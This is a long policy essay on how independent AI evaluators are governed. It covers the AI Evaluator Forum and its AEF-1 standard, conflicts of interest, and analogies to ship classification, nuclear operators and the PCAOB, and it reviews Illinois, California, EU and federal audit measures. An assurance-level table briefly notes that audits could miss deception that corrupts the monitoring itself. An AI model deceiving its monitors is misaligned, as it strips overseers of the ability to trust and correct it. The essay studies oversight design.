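Evaluators can form an association with common rules. Whether the rules work depends on who votes on them, who checks that members follow them, and what happens to members that break them.

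### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded the AI Evaluator Forum, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs it. Transluce's *Governance* describes the Forum as a network of third-party evaluators that work together on standards for oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counted twelve member organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, which is better known for digital rights advocacy than for testing models.

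The Forum's main public statement is an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared on 18 September, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and more than 200 people eventually signed it. The letter asks developers to meet five conditions:

- Embedded evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the developer, and their pay never depends on their findings.
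- Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding is secure even if they reach such conclusions.
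- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Neither the letter nor Transluce's description of the Forum explains how the twelve admit a new member, whether each has one vote, who pays the Forum's costs, or whether anyone can investigate or expel a member. These details would matter if, for example, two members accused another of hiding a payment from a developer. The members would have to decide who may ask for the accounts, whether the accused member can vote on its own case, and how many votes it takes to expel it. If they first discuss these questions during the dispute, they will probably choose answers that favor the side they want to win.

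### AEF-1, clause by clause

On 4 December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that an evaluator fills in for each evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements for access, resources and freedom of method, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its clauses on independence.

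| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for | Who mainly decides whether it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The evaluator |
| Conflicts of interest (section 2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts | The evaluator |
| Shares (section 2.4, item 3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competing developer's stake in the evaluator | The evaluator |
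| Employment (section 2.4, item 5) | The evaluator states whether its staff on the job also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator |
| Access | Open-ended queries to the model at least, and ideally a view of its internal workings | The developer |
| Time and computing power | Enough for thorough testing that can change direction as results come in | The developer |
| Freedom of method | The evaluator controls the scope and methods | Both |
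| Results | The evaluator is open about its methods and controls how it presents the results | Both |

The independence clauses have obvious gaps. Section 2.2 covers control by the developer whose system is being tested, but not control by that developer's competitors. In principle, OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, provided the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. Bak-Coleman gives a real case that raises a similar concern. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

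The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. A researcher who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from OpenAI, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The main American heart associations have stricter rules on competitors. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

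Bak-Coleman found such cases in published evaluations. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

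The general clause in section 2.4 arguably covers both cases, since a recent job is a potential conflict by any ordinary reading. But busy staff will answer the questions on the form and may not think about the general principle. The Forum could fix this by adding one question to the checklist about jobs, consulting and job offers in the previous four years.

### Declared, checked or enforced

Evaluators declare their own compliance with AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum lists three early adopters: Transluce, for its evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems; METR, for the *Frontier Risk Report*; and SecureBio, in its published principles. All three are non-profits, and two helped set up the Forum. The letter says conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that nobody is enforcing them yet.

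A declaration is still useful because it lets readers see where an evaluation fell short, as SecureBio's did for its four-day test of OpenAI's Astra model. But SecureBio could not have met the standard on its own, because OpenAI decided how long the test would last. Developers don't have to follow AEF-1, and an evaluator given too little time can only refuse the work. One refusal achieves little, but if all the qualified evaluators refused together, the developer would have to offer more time or launch without an outside test.

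Evaluators that act together take a legal risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A minimum testing period concerns quality more than price, so a court might be more likely to allow it. The Forum's legal risk would be lower still if each member published its own minimum and a law or a donor required it, because the members would then not be agreeing among themselves to turn customers away.

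### How membership and voting decide whose interests prevail

Developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies would set up its charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the work. They planned to consult governments and civil society, but being consulted does not give these groups a vote. The founders also limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so METR could not join.

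This affects what the association recommends. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the firms' own expertise. The developer decides when an assessment is appropriate. AEF-1 starts from what the evaluator needs to reach a sound conclusion. Both documents could describe the same three-week test, but they would lead to different decisions if the developer wanted to shorten it to one week.

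In 2023, researchers proposed a third design, an international consortium of developers and evaluators. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluators, that evaluators were duplicating some tests and neglecting others, and that competition would lower standards. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and coordinate the response if a test revealed a serious danger. That response would be difficult without developers as members, because only they can pause a model or share a fix. But as members, developers could also vote to weaken the rules that protect evaluators from them.

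Suppose an association of twelve evaluators and six developers is voting on a rule that would let evaluators publish after ten working days even if the developer objects. All six developers oppose the rule.

| Who votes | Votes needed to pass the rule | Evaluators the developers must win over to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve evaluators, simple majority | 7 of 12 | 6 |
| Twelve evaluators and six developers, simple majority | 10 of 18 | 3 |
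| Twelve evaluators and six developers, two-thirds majority | 12 of 18 | 1 |
| Six developers, simple majority | 4 of 6 | None |

Under the two-thirds rule, the developers need only one evaluator on their side, and they control access to the next model, which every evaluator wants. A consortium could avoid this by letting developers vote on matters such as computer security and emergency response, but not on publication, conflicts of interest or discipline.

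Counting votes can also overstate the number of independent views. Bak-Coleman traced many links among the Forum's members, their donors and AI companies. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Many members also rely on the same group of philanthropic funders, and some of those funders' money comes from people who invested in AI companies. If eight of twelve members depended on one foundation, an eight-to-four vote might reflect that funder's preferences more than a broad consensus. Bak-Coleman does not show that a donor changed any finding. He questions whether the public can be expected to trust the structure, and asks how readers would feel if investors in oil companies funded the oil industry's evaluators.

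Members with equal formal status can also have very different roles. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint testing exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and recorded what each of its ten member institutes did. The institutes that led each exercise, Singapore's and Britain's in 2025, also ran the models. Kenya's institute at first translated and annotated test data, and by 2025 it was designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no published record shows it running a model. An institute that contributes test questions but never runs the models will struggle to challenge the lead institute's interpretation of the results, however many votes it has.

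### Ship classification and the owners who switched societies

Ship classification societies write technical rules for a ship's structure and machinery and inspect ships against them. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it, while insurers, ports and governments rely on the certificate. Seven of the largest societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968.

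Classification societies could compete for business by being lenient. A shipyard might prefer the society whose rules allowed thinner steel, which made the ship cheaper to build. IACS members responded with common structural rules for oil tankers and bulk carriers, which took effect in April 2006. The members still compete on price and service, but a yard building one of these ships can no longer save steel by choosing a different member.

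Owners could also escape a strict inspector by switching societies. If a society told an owner to replace corroded plating by June, the owner could move the ship to another society in May. Under the IACS transfer procedure, the new society must obtain the ship's record from the old one, and the owner must complete overdue inspections and repairs before the new society issues its full certificate.

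AI evaluators could copy this rule. If a developer dropped an evaluator that had raised two unresolved objections, the next evaluator would ask the old one for a list of them, and would either examine both or state in its report that it had not. The developer would have to agree to this sharing in its original contract with the old evaluator, because it would have little reason to agree after the dispute.

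IACS can remove members. The Polish Register of Shipping lost its membership in 2000, after a bulk carrier it had classed sank, and regained it only in 2011. But membership didn't guarantee good inspections. The tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany in December 1999 with a certificate from RINA, an Italian member of IACS, and the French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution.

The European Union decided that it could not rely on the association alone. A 2009 regulation required the societies that inspect ships on behalf of EU governments to set up a separate body to assess and certify their quality systems. They created QACE, which can recommend improvements to one society or to all of them. The societies must provide its resources, but it must act independently of them. The European Commission also assesses each society at least every two years, and can fine it or withdraw its recognition.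 QACE can therefore criticise a society without needing its competitors' votes, and a society that ignores QACE risks trouble with the Commission, which can take away its business.

### Nuclear operators and confidential ratings

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

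Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes its own staff and experienced people from other companies' plants. The team watches the operators at work, reads maintenance records and interviews staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but INPO has long presented them at a gathering of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to face peers who know it. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums, so companies pay more for insurance when their plants are rated poorly.

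The companies had a strong reason to accept this. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident exceed the responsible company's insurance. AI evaluators have less reason to accept such an arrangement, because if one publishes a disastrously wrong report, the others may lose some credibility but may also gain its clients.

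INPO's private pressure sometimes failed. For years, INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but the company made too few changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the company's board, and its top executives left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator in the background. The industry could discipline a stubborn member much more easily once the government had shut its plant.

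After INPO began, unplanned automatic shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to around 90% in the early 2000s.

Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and replaced unreliable equipment. Ownership changed too, and Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the sale of plants into competitive electricity markets and the concentration of ownership were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance. That figure measures output, not safety, but it shows how much of the later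 improvement could have come from other causes.

### The chemical industry's promise without sanctions

The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to commit to guiding principles and, later, to codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years, companies reported their own progress. The association did not require outside checks and had no strong penalty for members that did little.

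Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 chemical facilities, owned by roughly 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Larger plants release more, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would release and measured each company's performance against that estimate. They then compared Responsible Care members with other companies.

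Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to take part. The programme did not speed up participants' improvement, and they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

Companies chose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to allow for this, and found that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In separate research, they found that participation reduced accidents. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion is much harder to hide than a slow leak and costs them more.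 The association began requiring outside certification of members' management systems in the 2000s.

### Testing the Forum against four conditions

The three industries suggest four conditions for an association that can keep its members' standards up. An expelled member has to lose something it values, or members will leave when the rules become inconvenient. Members need to see enough of one another's work to notice problems. No competitor, and no company under evaluation, should be able to veto a finding. Outsiders have to see that the association enforces its rules, because otherwise a weak member gets the same public credit as a strong one.

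| Condition | IACS and QACE | INPO | Early Responsible Care | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion is costly | Yes: insurers and governments value membership | Yes: insurance depends partly on INPO | Little: mainly reputation | Little so far |
| Members see one another's work | Partly: shared records when a ship moves | Yes: staff from other companies inspect | No | Partly: published checklists |
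| No veto over findings | Yes for QACE | Mostly: INPO's own teams rate plants | Companies reported on themselves | Members have none; some developers do |
| Outsiders see enforcement | Partly: expulsions and EU decisions | No: ratings are confidential | No | No known enforcement to see |

The Forum's greatest weakness is that expulsion may do little harm to its large members. METR did not need its membership to raise money or to get the best access that Anthropic offers. If the Forum expelled METR, the Forum might lose more credibility than METR would. A smaller evaluator without METR's reputation would suffer more, so the rules might bind only the small members. Donors could change this quickly by funding only evaluators that follow AEF-1 and accept peer inspection. Developers could do the same, but they would then gain influence over the association.

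The published checklists are more useful for observing evaluators than their critics acknowledge. Bak-Coleman could compare METR's answers with its staff's careers because METR had published the answers. But other members can't judge the testing itself without the run logs, which confidentiality agreements usually keep from them. INPO solved a similar problem by borrowing staff from other companies for each inspection. An evaluator could ask developers to clear one reviewer from another member for, say, one engagement in five.

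The Forum mostly avoids vetoes because its members do not approve one another's reports. But SecureBio, an early adopter of AEF-1, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review, and the Forum cannot overrule Anthropic. A complaint against a member would be harder to handle. If the other eleven members decided it, some would be the accused member's competitors and others its friends. A panel made up mostly of people from outside the field would be better able to judge it impartially.

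Enforcement is the easiest condition to start on. Each year the Forum could publish how many checklists it received, how many it compared with the underlying evidence, what errors it found and what the evaluators did about them. It could withhold confidential details, as INPO does, and still name a member that refused to correct a false declaration.

### Whether the members protect themselves

A group that writes the rules for its own market may write them to keep others out. The European Commission investigated IACS for this because its members classed most of the world's cargo fleet and other classification societies had trouble joining or getting the technical papers behind its rules. In 2009 IACS promised to publish objective membership criteria, let outsiders take part in its technical working groups, give them the papers, and create an independent appeals board. The Commission made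 those promises legally binding.

The Forum's letter is open to similar criticism. It would bar embedded evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the developer. This seems to rule out Accenture, which does sales work for Anthropic and competes with specialist evaluators for embedded work. The Forum also asks developers to take in several evaluators, which would mean more work for its members. Both conditions are sensible, but they could also benefit the Forum's members, so someone outside the Forum should decide whether Accenture meets the condition on commercial business.

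The rules may also favour the members' view of which risks matter. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that current plans for independent verification concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks. A model that screens job applicants can harm people without posing a catastrophic risk, and testing it requires knowledge of the employer's hiring process. The paper argues that evaluators should apply criteria that lawmakers have set rather than decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation. Some of these critics have a commercial interest too. Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a company that works on AI evaluation, and she signed the Forum's letter.

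The argument for letting evaluators write the rules is that they know the work best. An evaluator who has tried to test a model in four days knows what she had to leave out, while an outsider might not think to ask for open-ended queries or spare computing power. INPO's visiting inspectors run reactors themselves, so plant managers can't easily fool them. Testing methods also change within months, and a government committee would probably not keep up.

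This experience helps less with conflicts of interest. AEF-1 has 39 references, nearly all specific to AI, and by Bak-Coleman's count about a third of them cite its own authors' work. Medical journals learned long ago to ask about recent jobs as well as current ones. The Forum's members should therefore write the rules on access, time and test methods, while people from medicine, auditing and consumer groups should have at least half the votes on conflicts of interest and admission. New evaluators should be able to use AEF-1 without joining, apply under published criteria, and appeal to someone outside the membership if the Forum rejects them.

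## Accreditation, inspection and legal duties for evaluators

Membership in the AI Evaluator Forum is voluntary, and a firm that leaves can keep testing models. To stop a careless firm from working, someone outside the profession needs legal power over it. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither law makes anyone responsible for regularly inspecting evaluators' files to check the quality of their work.

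### Four kinds of outside check

Suppose a firm tests whether AI models can help someone make a dangerous virus. An accreditation body would examine the firm's methods, staff and finances, and then recognise it as competent and impartial for that kind of test. The recognition would not extend to the firm's cybersecurity work.

Personal certification applies to an individual, so a biologist who passed an examination in evaluation methods would keep her certificate if she left the firm for a competitor.

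An inspector reviews a finished engagement by reading its file, including the run logs, and deciding whether the evidence supports the report. If the inspector finds a serious failure, a disciplinary body can hold a hearing and then fine the firm, suspend it or ban the person responsible.

Certified staff at an accredited firm can still rush a four-day test. TÜV Rheinland was an officially recognised certifier throughout the PIP implant fraud, yet its auditors missed the gel discrepancy. An inspector reading TÜV's files might have caught it. But inspection usually comes after publication, and a firm can ignore the inspector's findings if nobody has the power to punish it.

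### Which ISO standard fits which AI work

Accreditation bodies such as Britain's UKAS judge firms against international standards. Three of them could apply to AI evaluators.

| Standard | Competence | Impartiality | AI work it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories | Validated methods, trained staff, an estimate of uncertainty, and comparison with other laboratories | The laboratory must keep identifying risks to its impartiality and reduce them | Repeatable tests, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks |
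| ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies | Inspectors with the right training and experience, whom the body observes at work | Pay must not influence results; the strictest category bars any part in designing or supplying the item | Expert judgement about one system, such as whether its safeguards suit its use |
| ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers of AI management systems | An audit team that understands AI technology and its risks as well as auditing | The certifier may not advise clients on the management systems that it certifies | Checks of a developer's policies, responsibilities and records |

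ISO/IEC 17025 would suit some of METR's work. It requires laboratories to estimate the uncertainty of their measurements, which METR already does in part by publishing time horizons under alternative assumptions. It also requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. If three firms ran the same test on the same model and one reported twice as many successes, an assessor would want to know why.

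The standard fits less well when an expert spends three weeks looking for an unknown weakness, because another expert might reasonably try something else. ISO/IEC 17020 leaves more room for professional judgement. Its 2012 edition also distinguishes fully independent inspectors from those that belong to the organisation they inspect, so a developer's in-house testers could not present themselves as a third party.

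ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. A developer could earn this certificate with clear policies, named managers and orderly records, and still release a model that helps criminals. The certificate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, and a government would be wrong to accept it in place of an evaluation.

### How the PCAOB inspects audits

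During accreditation visits, assessors mainly examine how a firm works. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, also judges individual audits a firm has finished.

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed or similar companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors decide which audits to review, and the firm has no say in the choice. They choose most audits because they are risky, for example because the client is in a troubled industry or has just made a large acquisition, and choose some at random. They usually concentrate on the difficult parts of each audit and question the people who did them.

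The choice of which files to inspect has to stay secret until the inspection begins. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former and current PCAOB staff. KPMG could then go back over those files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training tests.

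The most serious findings from Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspections concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with this deficiency.

| Inspection year | Big Four firms in the United States | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

A deficiency does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The auditor may have accepted a correct figure without checking it.

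The percentages also don't measure the average audit, because they depend on which audits inspectors choose. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, and 40% of the 100 risky ones and 10% of the 900 ordinary ones are deficient. The firm has 130 deficient audits, or 13%. If inspectors choose 40 risky audits and ten ordinary ones, they should expect 17 of the 50 to be deficient, or 34%. If they choose 25 of each the following year, the expected rate drops to 25%, even though the firm's work is no better.

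An inspector of AI evaluators could publish the results of the random selections separately, but with so few engagements the deficiency rate would be a rough estimate. If the inspector drew ten of a firm's 60 reports at random and found two deficient, the number of deficient reports among all 60 could plausibly be anywhere from two to 31. Details of what went wrong would be more useful than the percentage.

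The PCAOB also criticises firms' quality-control systems, but by law it keeps each criticism private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The threat of publication gives the firm a reason to act, but investors who read the first report don't learn what the problem was. An overseer of AI evaluators could shorten the period to three months, because a developer may release several models in a year.

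The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the work, and revoke a firm's registration, which the firm needs to audit listed companies in the United States. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down a rule that had made its members very hard to remove. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. The PCAOB was still operating in November 2026 and had recently approved changes to its inspections, which may make later deficiency rates harder to compare with those above.

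### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit for AI. A government would approve its standards, and the non-profit would accredit auditors, inspect their work, withdraw accreditation, and fine firms or refer serious cases for prosecution. Brundage and colleagues argue that a non-profit could pay staff more than a government department could, which matters because inspectors would need the skills that developers hire for.

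One suggested inspection method is re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with equivalent access. This would be the most convincing check available, but by the paper's rough estimates, a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. An overseer would therefore probably repeat a few audits in full and sample parts of the rest. The developer would also have to give a second team access.

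Alongside the overseer, Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. People would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). An organisation would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality management system. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, and academic researchers could train as auditors alongside their studies.

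The programme needs tiers because audits differ greatly in depth. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which would give readers more confidence than the one below.

| Level | Time and access | Who could do it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, with several model versions and some private information | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Any deliberate concealment |
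| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | An accredited organisation, with specialists where needed | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on computers, models and staff | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion |

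SecureBio spent four days with Astra, less time than even an AAL-1 audit usually takes. At AAL-2, an auditor needs people who can interview managers and notice when practice differs from policy, which a good programmer may never have done. A single licence for all four levels would either keep competent small firms out of AAL-1 work or let them attempt AAL-3 work without the staff for it. According to the paper, the top two levels are impractical for now, so an accreditation programme could start with the lower two.

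People from METR, Apollo, Transluce and UL Solutions are listed as authors, though this does not mean that they or their employers endorse every proposal. They know the work, but their organisations might later apply for accreditation, so somebody else should decide how hard the first examination is.

### Who may evaluate under the new laws

Lawmakers have so far adopted parts of this programme. The table covers enacted laws, a European code, a draft federal bill and the White House accord.

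| Measure | Who may evaluate | Who checks the evaluator | What follows from poor work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | A competent, independent third party that the developer hires | Nobody routinely, though state officials can read the reports | The auditor has no state licence to lose |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | A state agency after a complaint, or the accountancy board for accountants | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
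| California SB 813, with criteria due by January 2028 | Anyone, but the state designates firms with proven expertise | The same state agency, partly through yearly reports | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators that the developer appoints | The developer; the EU's AI Office supervises the developer | No direct penalty for the evaluator |
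| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Verification organisations with a federal licence | A federal centre that receives their results | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that the developer chooses | Nobody with legal power under the accord | The developer can hire somebody else |

### Illinois requires an audit but does not license auditors

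The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, as recorded in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

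The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper (2026)). Because developers write their own frameworks, an auditor may find that a developer kept its promise to test for biological risks before each release even if it tested badly. The law does require more than documentation, since the auditor must check whether the documented processes operate (Cooley (2026)). But an audit of compliance is a weaker check than an independent evaluation of the model.

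The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit method, and list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. These details come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis California's legislature used when considering its own bill. Requiring a signature is sensible because it puts one person's reputation at stake, as a founder's was when she read every report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signing improved results in financial auditing.

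The public sees only a high-level summary. The weakest part of the law is its test of who may audit. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including in the safety of frontier models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent of the accounting standards of that name, and Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for frontier systems.

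CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the statute leaves open who will perform the audits. A developer could pick a firm with an impressive name and little technical skill, and Illinois has no list of auditors from which to remove that firm.

### California's register and its designation

California will register AI auditors, but by July 2026 it had not passed a law requiring developers to hire them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

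From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). A test of whether a model can build a weapon would usually not count as a covered audit, so much of METR's work could continue without registration.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services and supplies its operating procedure. The state does not examine its skill first, so registration is much weaker than accreditation. But registered auditors take on real duties:

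- They may not audit a developer if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or if they would be judging their own work.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or discuss a job with the developer while taking part.
- People who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months may not take part.
- The team must together have the skills that the audit needs.
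- The report must state what the auditor could not assess, and the auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

These rules are stricter than the AEF-1 checklist. They would have barred the person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic who was discussing a job at Anthropic from working on a covered audit. The auditor's own employees can also report misconduct, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

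The law deems licensed accountants to meet the independence rules above if they follow their own professional standards. When the Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement avoids two sets of rules for one firm, but the board's investigators may know little about AI.

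SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria and its procedures for suspension by January 2028. Grounds for suspension must include conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). An evaluator that left its test network open to the internet, as happened in Irregular's tests, might have to defend its designation.

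Developers can still pay their own auditors under both California laws. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues considered that rule insufficient and wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

### The European code and the federal proposals

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience testing models, and adequate information security.

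A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the developer judge who is qualified. The AI Office can challenge that judgement and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. However, it supervises developers and cannot remove a poor evaluator from any list.

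In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their results. Large developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year. This measure is the closest in the table to the PCAOB, because the centre could both read the audits and revoke the licence.

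The White House accord binds nobody in law either, so a company that hired a weak evaluator would break no rule.

### When a developer sues its evaluator

An evaluator can be sued even when its work is careful. In a hypothetical case, a firm with an annual budget of $6 million reports that a model's safeguards failed on 38 of 200 dangerous requests. Two hospitals cancel their contracts with the developer, which sues the firm for $50 million, claiming that the report is false and reveals confidential information.

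Under American law, the developer would have to prove that the report contained a false statement of fact. If the court treated the developer as a public figure, it would also have to prove that the firm knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The firm's run logs, dated protocol and reviewer's notes would be its best defence. Even if they showed that 12 of the 38 answers were harmless, the firm would probably win on this claim because it had made the mistake despite an honest process. The confidentiality claim is more dangerous, because a true statement can still break a contract. Even if the firm won on both claims, a defence costing $1.5 million would use a quarter of its annual budget.

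A lawsuit over a published evaluation can last much longer than an AI model stays on sale. In 1970, *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander around the room. Bose sued the publisher, Consumers Union, and won at trial, but an appeals court reversed the judgment and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1984.

Brundage and colleagues worry that small auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of such suits. They propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith, disclose their findings responsibly and follow established practice. It would cover the honest error by the firm in the example, but would not protect the firm if it had skipped its review or published stolen secrets. Even without such a law, developers can promise by contract not to sue evaluators or cut off their access for good-faith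 work, and signatories of the European code already accept a version of this for some outside researchers.

If legal protection went so far that neither the developer nor the auditor could be liable, people harmed by a model that a careless auditor had approved would have nobody to sue. American courts already limit claims against financial auditors by outsiders who relied on their work, partly because damages could far exceed the audit fee. An AI safe harbour should therefore protect auditors more when they report problems with a model than when they offer reassurance without evidence.

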